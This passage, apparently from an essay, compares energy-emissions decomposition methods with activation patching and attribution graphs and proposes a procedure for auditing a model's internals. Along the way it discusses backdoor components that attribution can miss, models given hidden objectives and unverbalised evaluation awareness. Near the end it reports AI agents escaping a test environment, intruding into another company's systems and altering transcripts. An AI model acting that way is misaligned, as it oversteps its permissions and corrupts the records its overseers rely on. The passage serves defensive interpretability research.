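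Emissions across 46 sectors, excluding energy supply, rose by 29 per cent. Growth in production alone added twice that amount. Shifts towards cleaner sectors, lower energy intensity and changes of fuel removed half of what production growth added, and the shift between sectors accounted for two-thirds of that reduction. The cancellation ratio is 3.0.

Löfgren and Muller warn against relying on such sums, because a factor that raises emissions in some years and lowers them in others can have a total close to zero. Adding a year or two can then change the conclusion. Basic metals show how unstable the totals can be:

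| Period | Production | Energy intensity | Fuel mix | Net change in emissions (tonnes) | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2004 | +130% | −43% | +13% | +711,000 | 1.9 |
| 1993–2006 | +1,366% | −1,080% | −186% | +73,000 | 26.3 |

The percentages are shares of the net change. Two more years of data reversed the sign of the fuel effect and raised the cancellation ratio from 1.9 to 26.3, mostly because the net change had become small. Löfgren and Muller therefore report whether each factor raised or lowered emissions in most individual years. If a factor had clear effects that kept changing direction, they mark it "±" instead of giving a total near zero.

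### What analysts use

Ang compared the methods in 2004 and concluded that LMDI was the best choice for most purposes. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) was a practical guide for analysts who found the earlier literature too technical, and the method spread widely.

Wang and Yang (2023), in *Decomposition analysis applied to energy and emissions*, reviewed 983 studies published between 2016 and 2021. LMDI dominated the 602 studies that used index decomposition, the approach described here. Another 314 used structural decomposition, which also traces how demand for one sector's products affects the sectors that supply it. Methods related to Laspeyres were still the most common in that group, especially one that averages over every order in which the factors can change and is equivalent to Sun's method, but LMDI was becoming more common. The remaining 67 used an approach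 based on production theory.

The International Energy Agency uses decomposition to assess how much efficiency has affected global energy use, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it to examine what drives carbon emissions. Both uses describe past changes, and Löfgren and Muller stress that decomposition cannot establish causes by itself. Wang and Yang found that researchers increasingly combine it with statistical models or simulations of the energy system to investigate why the factors changed.

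## How far does the comparison with energy decomposition hold?

Energy economists and researchers who patch activations both start with a change in some number and divide it among causes that act together. When the number is a product of factors, the main methods in both fields can be derived from the same integral, and activation patching matches the Laspeyres and Paasche methods exactly. The match is much weaker for LMDI, the method energy analysts use most, because signals inside a network often change sign. No published study appears to apply index decomposition to a network's internal components, so this comparison is derived from the two fields' formulas and has not been tested on a real model.

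### One integral and a choice of path

Suppose V is the product of n factors, and each factor moves gradually from a starting value to a final value. A small change in one factor changes V by that amount times the product of the other factors. Adding up these small effects gives

contribution of factor k = ∫ V d(ln xₖ) = ∫ (product of the other factors) dxₖ

The first form underlies Divisia indices and requires factors that are never zero. The second form also works for zero and negative values. Along any path from start to end, the contributions sum to the total change in V.

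At each point on a straight path, all factors have completed the same fraction t of their change. With two factors, the average value of the other factor is then halfway between its starting and final values, which gives Sun's formula. The straight-path method is also Integrated Gradients, because the product of the other factors is the gradient of V with respect to xₖ.

The straight path gives the Shapley value too. At fraction t, each of the other factors equals (1 − t) × its starting value + t × its final value. Multiplying these out gives one term for every way of setting the other factors to their starting or final values. A term with s final values has the weight tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ, and averaging over t gives

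average weight = s! (n − 1 − s)! ÷ n!

which is the weight in Shapley's formula. The three methods therefore agree on a product with any number of factors.

LMDI comes from a path on which each factor grows or shrinks at a constant percentage rate. The logarithm of each factor then changes steadily, so its contribution is

ln(final value ÷ starting value) × average of V along the path

V also changes at a constant rate on this path, and its average is L, the logarithmic mean of its starting and final values. This partly answers Muller's criticism that LMDI had no theoretical support because it was not based on approximating an integral. LMDI has that basis only when the factors follow this path and never reach zero.

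Other paths divide the interaction differently. Fernández Vázquez, Los and Ramos Carvajal (2008), in *Using Additional Information in Structural Decomposition Analysis*, let each factor complete a fraction t^θ of its change by time t, so a factor with a large θ changes late. With two factors, the first one's share of the interaction is

θ₁ ÷ (θ₁ + θ₂)

Equal values of θ give an equal split. If one factor finishes changing before the other begins, the later one gets the whole interaction.

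Choosing a method therefore amounts to assuming a path. Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, likewise concluded that any price index comparing two periods is the integral along some curve. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a related result for attribution. Any method that is linear and continuous in the model is a weighted sum of the model's outputs over possible inputs. The choice of method determines the weights, some of which may be negative.

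### Earlier work that comes close

Economists were using the formula for Integrated Gradients long before 2017. Harrison, Horridge and Pearson (2000), in *Decomposing Simulation Results with Respect to Exogenous Shocks*, studied models that simulate how a whole economy adjusts to a change in policy. They divided the policy change into small equal steps, multiplied each step by the gradient at that point and added up the results. In the working paper, they said they weren't sure whether the method was new.

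Their main example is a simulation in which ten regions remove barriers to imports and North America loses $2,252 million in welfare. The table divides this loss, in millions of dollars, among three groups of barriers. APEC is a group of Pacific Rim economies.

| Method | Among APEC members | APEC's barriers to others | Others' barriers to APEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range over the six possible orders | −6,611 to +2,762 | −18,148 to −10,108 | +8,980 to +17,936 |
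| Average of the six orders | −2,039 | −13,900 | +13,686 |
| Straight path | −973 | −14,887 | +13,608 |

The cancellation ratio on the straight path is 13.1. Even the sign of the first group's contribution depends on which barriers the regions remove first. Averaging over the six orders gives the Shapley value, which differs from the straight-path result because the model is not a simple product. Harrison and colleagues show that the two would be identical if welfare were a quadratic function of the barriers.

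Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two agree exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear part, in which no term contains a variable more than once, and separate functions of single variables. Products meet this condition, but deep networks generally don't. Even a single ReLU can make the two differ, as in the earlier heart-attack example.

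The work that comes closest to connecting the two fields is from banking. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) applies both LMDI and Shapley values to forecasts of loan losses. A bank makes these forecasts by multiplying the outputs of separate models, such as the probability that a borrower defaults and the share of the debt the bank would then lose. When the forecast is wrong, the bank wants to know how much of the error came from each model.

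Mei and Lin also explain that LMDI calculates Shapley values for the logarithm of the forecast, then rescales them to sum to the actual error. The rescaling breaks linearity, although the results still add up across loans and months if the analyst decomposes each loan and month separately. Losing linearity would matter in a language model, because linearity ensures that a component's contribution to a logit difference equals its contribution to one logit minus its contribution to the other.

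Some of the bank's models could be neural networks, but each network gets a single score, which Mei and Lin do not divide among its neurons or layers.

### Patching as Laspeyres and Paasche

Patching can be compared with energy decomposition by treating the corrupted run as the start and the clean run as the end, with the component and everything that bypasses it as the two factors. Denoising changes the component while the rest of the network stays in its starting state, just as the Laspeyres method changes activity or intensity while holding the other at its starting value. Noising measures the same change with the rest of the network in its final state, as the Paasche method does.

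The match covers the residual as well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divide the whole difference between the clean and corrupted scores into three parts:

total effect = PIE + PDE + INT

PDE, the pure direct effect, is the counterpart of PIE for the rest of the network. Both start from the corrupted run, and INT is what remains, so it is the Laspeyres residual. This holds even if the network isn't a product, because the four runs measure each quantity directly.

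| Energy method | Patching equivalent | Head L9H9 |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres effect | PIE (denoising) | 2.575 |
| Paasche effect | NIE (noising) | 0.294 |
| Laspeyres residual | INT | −2.281 |
| Sun's equal split | (PIE + NIE) ÷ 2 | 1.43 |

The last figure is the Shapley value in a game with two players, the head and the rest of the network. It leaves no residual, but it hides how much the head's effect depends on the rest. L9H6, another name mover, has a PIE of 1.085 and an NIE of −0.473, which average to 0.31. A reader couldn't tell from the average that corrupting this head in a clean run improves the score.

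Equal splitting hides even more for the 118 heads outside the name circuit. They raise the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when it isn't, so their Shapley value is only 0.18. The circuit gets about 3.50. The two values satisfy completeness because they sum to the full effect of 3.68. But a reader who saw only those values would conclude that the other heads hardly matter.

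Another problem with calculating (PIE + NIE) ÷ 2 separately for every head is that the results generally don't sum to the total. An example from Sun and Sundararajan shows why. A firm's spending on an imported good is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90.

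| Factor | Others at start | Others at end | Average of the two | Shapley value | LMDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1.0 | 18.0 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Price | 44.0 | 82.5 | 63.3 | 62.3 | 68.6 |
| Exchange rate | 2.0 | 30.0 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 11.2 |
| Sum | 47.0 | 130.5 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 86.0 |

The average overshoots the true change of 86 because it gives each of the three factors half of the three-way interaction, which adds up to one and a half times the interaction. The Shapley value gives each factor a third. Computing exact Shapley values for 144 heads would require a model run for every combination of heads.

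Economists keep completeness with less computation by changing the factors one at a time in some order, repeating the calculation in the reverse order, and averaging the two results. In the spending example, this gives 9.5, 60.5 and 16.0, which sum to 86. Fernández Vázquez and colleagues report that in economic data the result is usually very close to the average over all orders. This procedure would take fewer than 300 runs for the heads of GPT-2 small, but its accuracy there is unknown because heads interact in larger groups and in both directions.

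### When a factor changes sign

Multiplication is common inside transformers. Attention heads multiply attention weights by values, and the MLPs in many recent models multiply each signal by a gate, a number that controls how much of the signal gets through. The signals can be positive or negative.

Suppose a gate rises from 1 to 3 while the value it multiplies goes from 2 to −1. The product falls from 2 to −3, a change of −5. On a straight path, the average value is 0.5 and the average gate is 2, so

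- gate's contribution = 2 × 0.5 = +1
- value's contribution = −3 × 2 = −6

LMDI is undefined here because it uses the logarithm of −3 ÷ 2, which is negative. It also assumes a path along which the quantity changes at a constant percentage rate, and no such path exists between these two values because it would have to cross zero.

An analyst can make every logarithm in LMDI exist by adding a constant to the value, but the answer then depends on that arbitrary constant. Adding 5 makes the value go from 7 to 4, and subtracting 5 times the gate separately keeps the product the same. LMDI then gives the gate +0.19 and the value −5.19. Adding 10 instead gives +0.32 and −5.32. The straight path gives +1 and −6 in both cases. Sun and Sundararajan call this property affine scale invariance and recommend it for quantities without a natural zero, such as temperature. Many directions in a network's activations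 also lack a natural zero, unlike energy use.

Another option is to split the change at the moment the value crosses zero and take the limit of LMDI on each side. This attributes 0 to the gate and −5 to the value. The gate would still get 0 if it rose to 300, even though the product would then fall to −300 instead of −3.

Zeros are a problem even without a change of sign. Many neurons are inactive on one prompt and active on another. If one factor is such a neuron's activation and the other is its effect on the output per unit of activation, the limit of LMDI attributes the whole change to the activation. Mei and Lin also have zeros in their data, because a borrower either defaults or doesn't, and they replace them with a number such as 10⁻¹⁵. This barely affects the total forecast error, but the gas example in the previous section shows that individual contributions can converge slowly as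 the substitute approaches zero.

Sign changes also make the choice of path matter more. Each row of the next table shows a different path between the same two states of the gate and value.

| Path | Gate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gate changes first | +4 | −9 |
| Straight path | +1 | −6 |
| Gate changes slowly at first (θ = 2), value steadily (θ = 1) | 0 | −5 |
| Value changes first | −2 | −3 |

Depending on the path, the gate's contribution can be positive, negative or zero. In an energy decomposition where all factors stay positive and each moves in only one direction, the path can change the size of a factor's contribution but not its sign. Higher activity, for example, always adds to energy use. An auditor who reports that a gate in a network supports or opposes an answer may therefore be reporting a consequence of the path.

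### A definition compared with a trained network

Energy use equals activity times intensity by definition. Sun and Sundararajan limit their method to functions like this, which are known exactly and "not learned from data". They contrast such functions with statistical models, whose form an analyst has to estimate.

A trained network meets part of this requirement. Its weights were learned from data but are now fixed, so anyone who has them can calculate the output exactly. The greater difficulty is that the network doesn't come with a short list of meaningful factors. An economist knows what activity and intensity are before starting, while a researcher may spend months working out what one attention head does. A different way of dividing the network into components could also be equally valid.

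The form of the function differs too. Components add their outputs to the residual stream. Sun and Sundararajan prove that a sum of separate functions has only one possible attribution if the method satisfies completeness, linearity and the null player axiom. Direct effects on a logit are therefore the same on every path, provided the final rescaling stays fixed. The path matters for indirect effects, where later layers multiply signals or respond nonlinearly.

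The straight path also scales better than exact Shapley values. Mei and Lin need to run eight combinations of their three component models, each taking at most two seconds for 40,000 loans over 24 months. Every additional component doubles the number of combinations. The straight path needs only enough small steps to follow the function's curvature, and each step gives the gradient for all components at once.

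### Two dates compared with two prompts

An economy actually passes through the years between two dates, so economists can look for evidence about the path it took. Fernández Vázquez and colleagues used information from intermediate years to estimate θ for labour costs in Spanish industries between 1980 and 1994. The division of the interaction that best fitted the data often differed substantially from an equal split.

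Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, call this kind of problem fundamentally different from explaining a single prediction by a model. They use Shapley values and the straight path to explain changes in business statistics. In one example, the share of successful requests to an online service falls from 71 to 67 per cent because traffic has shifted to the worse of its two data centres, even though the share rises at both.

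The same formulas apply to energy decomposition and network attribution, so the mathematics doesn't justify such a sharp distinction. The two differ in their evidence. The baseline in a network attribution is usually a prompt or image that the analyst chose, and the model never moved from it to the input under study. There is no historical path to guess, so Muller's objection to zero residuals doesn't apply in the same form.

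A researcher studying a neural network can run experiments that an economist can't. Nobody can rerun 1990 with the energy intensity of 2000, so an economist calculates the result from the identity and assumes that activity would have been the same. A researcher can put one head's clean activation into a corrupted run and measure what happens, including how later layers respond. The Laspeyres and Paasche effects are then measurements of the model, though the mixed state may not occur with any real prompt.

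Even the phrase "straight path" is ambiguous in a network, because the path can be straight between two activations or between two inputs. Liu and colleagues use a straight path between inputs, so the activations follow whatever route the network produces as the input changes. If the gate in the example changed slowly at first while the value changed steadily, the gate's contribution would be 0 along a straight line between inputs and +1 along a straight line between activations. An economist could settle this disagreement by finding data for the years in between, but someone analysing a network has to decide which comparison answers the question.

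## Which properties should an audit of a model's internals require?

An auditor should require consistency in aggregation, the ability to handle changes of sign, and a residual that stays visible. Completeness is useful mainly as a check on the arithmetic. Time reversal and the null player axiom help less, and implementation invariance can hide offsetting components. Energy economists would rank these properties differently because they want to explain a change that has already happened, whereas an auditor wants to know how a model might behave on untested inputs.

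### What an audit needs to find out

The audit question is whether a model could contain a mechanism that matters on some input but scores near zero on the inputs tested. A zero score answers a narrower question than this. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish three things that "irrelevant" can mean for a feature of a prediction function:

- Globally irrelevant: changing the feature never changes the output, whatever the other features are.
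- Locally irrelevant: the output doesn't depend on the feature anywhere near the current input.
- Irrelevant at a point: the slope of the output is zero at the current input.

An auditor needs evidence that a component is globally irrelevant, meaning that no change in its activation would affect the score. Global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, but not the reverse. Suppose a component with activation x adds ReLU(x − 3) to the score. At x = 1 the component is locally irrelevant, because small changes in x don't affect the score, but at x = 5 it adds 2. A gradient on one prompt can therefore show only local irrelevance. Activation patching gives stronger evidence because it compares two values of x that may be far apart, but it doesn't show the effect of a third value.

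### Completeness and consistency in aggregation

A completeness check can reveal omissions. If contributions should sum to 2.0 but sum to 1.4, the auditor has left something out or the software has a bug. The check takes almost no effort, so an auditor using a method that guarantees completeness should always run it. But passing it doesn't show that the total has been divided correctly among the parts. In the four-component example from the first section, the layer scores (0 and 2.0) pass just as the component scores do. Muller's objection to judging energy decompositions by their residual applies here too.

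Consistency in aggregation is more useful because it lets an auditor find out why a layer scores zero. If the scores of a layer's components must sum to the layer's score, then a layer score of zero means either that every component scores zero or that positive and negative scores cancel. The auditor can tell which by looking at the components' scores. The path contributions of Liu and colleagues are consistent in aggregation at every level.

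Activation patching lacks it, but the gap is measurable. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

effect of patching a group = sum of the members' separate effects + interactions among them

Suppose a layer has two heads, and patching the whole layer has no effect. If the heads' separate effects are +3.0 and −3.0, the interaction is zero and the two effects offset each other. If the separate effects are +3.0 and +1.0, the interaction is −4.0, and the zero comes from how the heads affect each other. An auditor who measured only the layer could not distinguish these cases.

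The main argument against relying on this property is that it sets no stopping point. An auditor can keep dividing the network into smaller parts and will usually find more cancellation, some of it created by the division itself. A sensible place to stop is the finest level at which the auditor can change one part without changing the others, because the auditor can then test the result by intervening.

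### Two axioms that do little for an auditor

The null player axiom helps prevent false alarms, but it does not prevent misses and can even require them. If a backdoor component is inactive on both the tested input and the baseline, it never changes the score in any combination, so the axiom requires its contribution to be zero.

Implementation invariance suits attribution to the words in a prompt, but it would be harmful in an audit of a model's internals. If a network gains two parts that contribute +3.0 and −3.0 on every input, it still computes the same function. An implementation-invariant method would therefore treat the old and new networks identically and could not reveal the added parts.

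An auditor has reason to see two parts of a model that offset each other, even if together they have no effect on the output for any tested input. They may not offset each other on untested inputs. Even if they do so exactly on every input, further training could change one part and not the other.

### Changes of sign and of direction

Activations and their effects often change sign between two prompts, which rules out LMDI but not Integrated Gradients or patching. But a method that can handle sign changes can still give an ambiguous score. For the gate and value in the previous section, the gate's contribution was +4 if it changed first and −2 if it changed last. An auditor who finds that a contribution's sign depends on the order of changes should report both figures, because a single average would wrongly suggest that the component has a definite direction.

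Patching in only one direction fails time reversal, which requires that swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" change only the sign of an effect. For the name mover L9H9, noising gives an effect of 0.294, but repeating the procedure with the labels swapped gives −2.575, not −0.294. Averaging the noising and denoising effects would restore time reversal but hide the gap between them, so an auditor should report both effects.

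### Should the residual be spread out or kept visible?

An attribution can leave two things unassigned, interactions and reconstruction error. An interaction belongs jointly to components the auditor has identified, so there is some reason to divide it among them, as J. W. Sun did for energy. Reconstruction error comes from activity that the auditor's features fail to capture. Nothing links this activity to the features the auditor found, so there is no good reason to divide the error among them.

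Suppose the features in the four-component example capture A, C and D perfectly but only a third of B. B then appears to contribute −1.0 instead of −3.0, and the remaining −2.0 is residual. The table compares leaving the residual visible with spreading it over the components in proportion to their absolute contributions.

| | Residual visible | Residual spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | +2.14 |
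| B | −1.0 | −1.29 |
| C | +2.5 | +1.79 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.64 |
| Residual | −2.0 | 0 |
| Net | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Positive total | 5.5 | 3.93 |

The network gives the unwanted answer when the score exceeds 4.0. With the residual visible, the auditor can see that the score could reach 5.5 if all the negative contributions failed. If the residual is spread out instead, the worst case appears to be 3.93, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the score can't exceed the limit, even though both columns satisfy completeness.

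Attribution graphs show the residual. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced these graphs at Anthropic, where researchers used them to study known entities and refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method trains a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using a small number of active learned features. A graph shows how the prompt's tokens and the active features affect one another and the logits.

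The features don't reproduce the MLPs perfectly. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised error was 21.7 per cent. The graph therefore includes error nodes, which add back whatever the features missed. With them, the graph's activations and logits match the model's exactly on that prompt. An error node has links to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so an analyst can see how much the error contributes but not where it came from.

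Ameisen and colleagues also report how much of a graph's influence passes through features rather than error nodes. In one representative graph from an 18-layer research model, features and tokens supplied 80 per cent of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61 per cent of the influence from the prompt reached the output without passing through an error node. They call the first figure a "completeness score", which is different from the completeness axiom.

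Error nodes are sometimes the most important part of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. If their method had spread the error over the known features, the explanation would have been tidier but would have had no basis.

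A residual can also contain what an auditor is looking for. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gave a Mistral model and a Qwen model hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. It described each model's activations with features shared by a set of reference models, then trained a sparse autoencoder on what those features left unexplained. The autoencoder's features were on average 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on text that showed the hidden objective as on control text. This test favoured the residual, because the researchers had chosen objectives that none of the reference models had. Still, an auditor who had spread the residual over the shared features would have lost this evidence.

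*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the influence of error nodes as one of many inputs to a classifier for mistakes in a model's reasoning. An auditor could similarly treat an unusually large residual as a warning that the model is doing something the features don't describe.

An error node is one vector, and its effect on a score is one number, so two mechanisms the features miss can offset each other within the node. A small residual therefore doesn't prove that the features have captured everything important.

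### How attribution graphs rank negative links

An attribution graph can have millions of links, so analysts prune it before they read it. Ameisen and colleagues first make every link's weight positive, either by taking absolute values or by setting negative weights to zero. They rescale the weights so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and store them in a matrix A. The total influence of each node on each other node, over routes of every length, is

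influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They then keep the most influential nodes, up to about 80 per cent of the total influence on the logits, and the links that carry about 98 per cent of the remaining influence.

The two ways of removing minus signs are not equivalent. We can treat A, B, C and D in the example as nodes with one direct link each to the score, and keep the smallest set of nodes that accounts for at least 80 per cent of the influence.

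| Treatment of negative links | A | B | C | D | Nodes kept | Their net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 33% | 33% | 28% | 6% | A, B, C | 2.5 |
| Set to zero | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0% | A, C | 5.5 |

Setting negative links to zero removes both components that suppress the unwanted answer. Taking absolute values keeps B, and Ameisen and colleagues do this in their published algorithm.

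Absolute values also help when direct and indirect effects cancel. Suppose a feature has a direct link of +5 to the score and is the only input to a second feature, which has a link of −5 to the score. The first feature's net effect is zero, but its influence is ½ + ½ = 1, the highest possible. The graph therefore highlights a feature that would show no effect under activation patching.

The ranking also misses other effects. Each link already sums every route that runs only through attention heads and the residual stream, so positive and negative routes can cancel before the analyst takes the absolute value. More importantly, the graph normally includes only active features, so it omits an inhibited feature, such as "can't answer" when a name is familiar, along with its links. Comparing pairs of prompts can recover such features. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for inactive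 features that would become active if the analyst ablated just one other feature.

Later work has continued to use absolute weights. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines influence as a signed quantity but selects features by its absolute value. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) keeps the links with the largest absolute scores, then removes anything no longer connected to the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses error nodes and the same 80 and 98 per cent thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues.

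Absolute values are right for deciding which contributions to keep when pruning, but the report to the auditor should restore the signs. It should also state what pruning removed, since the remaining contributions no longer sum to the score. *DifFRACT* (2026), a circuit-tracing method for image generators, keeps every error node and measures this loss. Pruning cut the links roughly tenfold and raised the average error in the sums by about 4 percentage points.

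### A procedure for reporting opposing contributions

No single property answers the audit question, so the best approach is to report the figures that a net score hides and then test them. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a score and a limit at which the model's behaviour changes, such as the point where complying with a harmful request becomes more likely than refusing.
2. Attribute the score at two levels, such as layers and components. For each layer, report the positive total, the negative total and the net.
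3. Report the interaction, the residual and anything removed by pruning on separate lines.
4. List the oppositions large enough to push the score past the limit if one side failed.
5. Intervene on each side separately, then on both together.
6. Repeat these interventions on other inputs, especially ones where one side is inactive.

For the four-component example, steps 2 and 3 give this report:

| | Positive | Negative | Net |
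|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | +3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | +2.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Interaction | | | 0 |
| Residual | | | 0 |
| Whole network | +5.5 | −3.5 | +2.0 |

Layer 1 now stands out despite its net contribution of zero. The score is 2.0 below the limit of 4.0, so the auditor should investigate any negative contribution larger than 2.0 in magnitude, which includes B but not D. This rule could miss many small negative contributions that fail together, so the auditor should also test groups whose combined contribution exceeds 2.0 in magnitude.

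The separate interventions confirm that A and B have real and opposite effects. The auditor then looks for inputs where B fails but A does not, as in the first section. If B weakens only when A does, the offset looks more reliable.

Suppose a search of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts finds no failure. By the statistical rule of three, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on prompts drawn the same way is below about 3 in 10,000. This bound does not cover prompts an attacker designs or kinds of prompt missing from the sample.

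Attribution patching scores near zero need an error limit. Zhang and Wang's reliability score does not work near zero, so they recommend a limit on the absolute error instead. An estimate of 0.05 with a possible error of 0.02 is good evidence of a small net effect, but the same estimate with a possible error of 3.0 is almost uninformative. Their limit depends on how fast the curvature changes, which they had to estimate. The resulting bound on the error left after correcting for curvature held for 82 per cent of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, so an auditor should not treat it as a guarantee.

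An auditor's interventions should also let attention respond and, where possible, use activations from real prompts, because the result is then more likely to reflect something the model could do in use. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed when they intervene, which would hide any opposition that works by redirecting attention. They also often have to set a feature to a negative multiple of its usual activation before the output changes meaningfully.

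Another problem is that the first step of a graph is almost certain to pass such a test. The researchers calculated the link from feature X to feature Y from the same fixed weights, so changing X changes Y nearly automatically. The effects further along the graph are more informative. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect of ablating it. But they compared absolute sizes, so this doesn't show that the graphs get the signs right.

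### What the procedure costs and what it misses

The positive and negative totals take almost no extra computation, because the auditor already has the scores to add up. Measuring how each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads interacts with the rest of the model takes 290 runs per pair of prompts. Correcting one doubtful estimate with Zhang and Wang's method takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass.

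Testing on other inputs multiplies the number of runs. An auditor who tests 20 large oppositions on 100 further prompts needs 6,000 patched runs, because each opposition takes three interventions per prompt (one on each side and one on both). This is manageable for a few important scores but not for everything a model does.

Learned features require much more computation at the start. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training them for a model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. For a model with 9 billion parameters, and with more features and more training data, they estimate 3,844 hours. Analysts can then reuse the features for every prompt. Reading the graphs is also slow, because a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. On one prompt about an acronym, raising the share of influence kept from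 80 to 95 per cent increased the number of nodes from 55 to 236.

Even a careful auditor following this procedure could miss mechanisms that are inactive on every tested input. Searching for inactive features that a single ablation would activate would catch some of these, but not a mechanism that activates only when two inhibitors fail at once. The procedure could also miss offsets inside a single feature or error node, and interactions that appear only in large groups. An auditor can therefore use it to find hidden oppositions, but not to certify that none exist.

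### How audits use attribution in 2026

According to published accounts, recent audits have relied less on attribution than on methods that read or change a model's activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of the model turns an activation into a text description, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the text, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the descriptions to find cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and they checked these findings with independent methods.

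Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, explains that the outputs of older tools such as attribution graphs are complex and not self-explanatory. Besides being easier to read, text descriptions can help auditors find cancellation because they describe what an activation contains, regardless of how much it changes the output. A mechanism could therefore appear in them even when something else offsets its effect. However, they don't show whether the mechanism affects the answer or what offsets it. An auditor could use them to decide which components to test.

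Interventions can also find problems that tests based only on inputs and outputs miss. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests for bias by changing how a model represents a concept internally and measuring the effect on its predictions. This often revealed substantial bias where input-output tests showed little.

*Pando* (2026) compares auditing methods on models built to explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as any method that examined its internals. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution was useful, but most other internal methods were not. An automated search through 78 experiments found only modest improvements over gradient-based attribution. These results support using attribution in audits, especially when a model's explanations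 might be missing or misleading, but *Pando* doesn't test whether reporting positive and negative contributions separately would help.

Outside investigators cannot always examine a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. By Henry's count, the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in METR's 91-page report. METR also found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, so independent evidence from the model's internals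 would have been valuable.

Research teams at two large laboratories have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now favours working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team announced a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to achieve. The team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months, including investigating the causes of bad behaviour and monitoring models' internal activity.

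Lindsey says the need is urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor deployed models, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. An auditor in 2026 therefore can't expect a full decomposition of a frontier model. It is more realistic to ask for the opposing contributions to a few important scores, such as the model's tendency to refuse a dangerous request.
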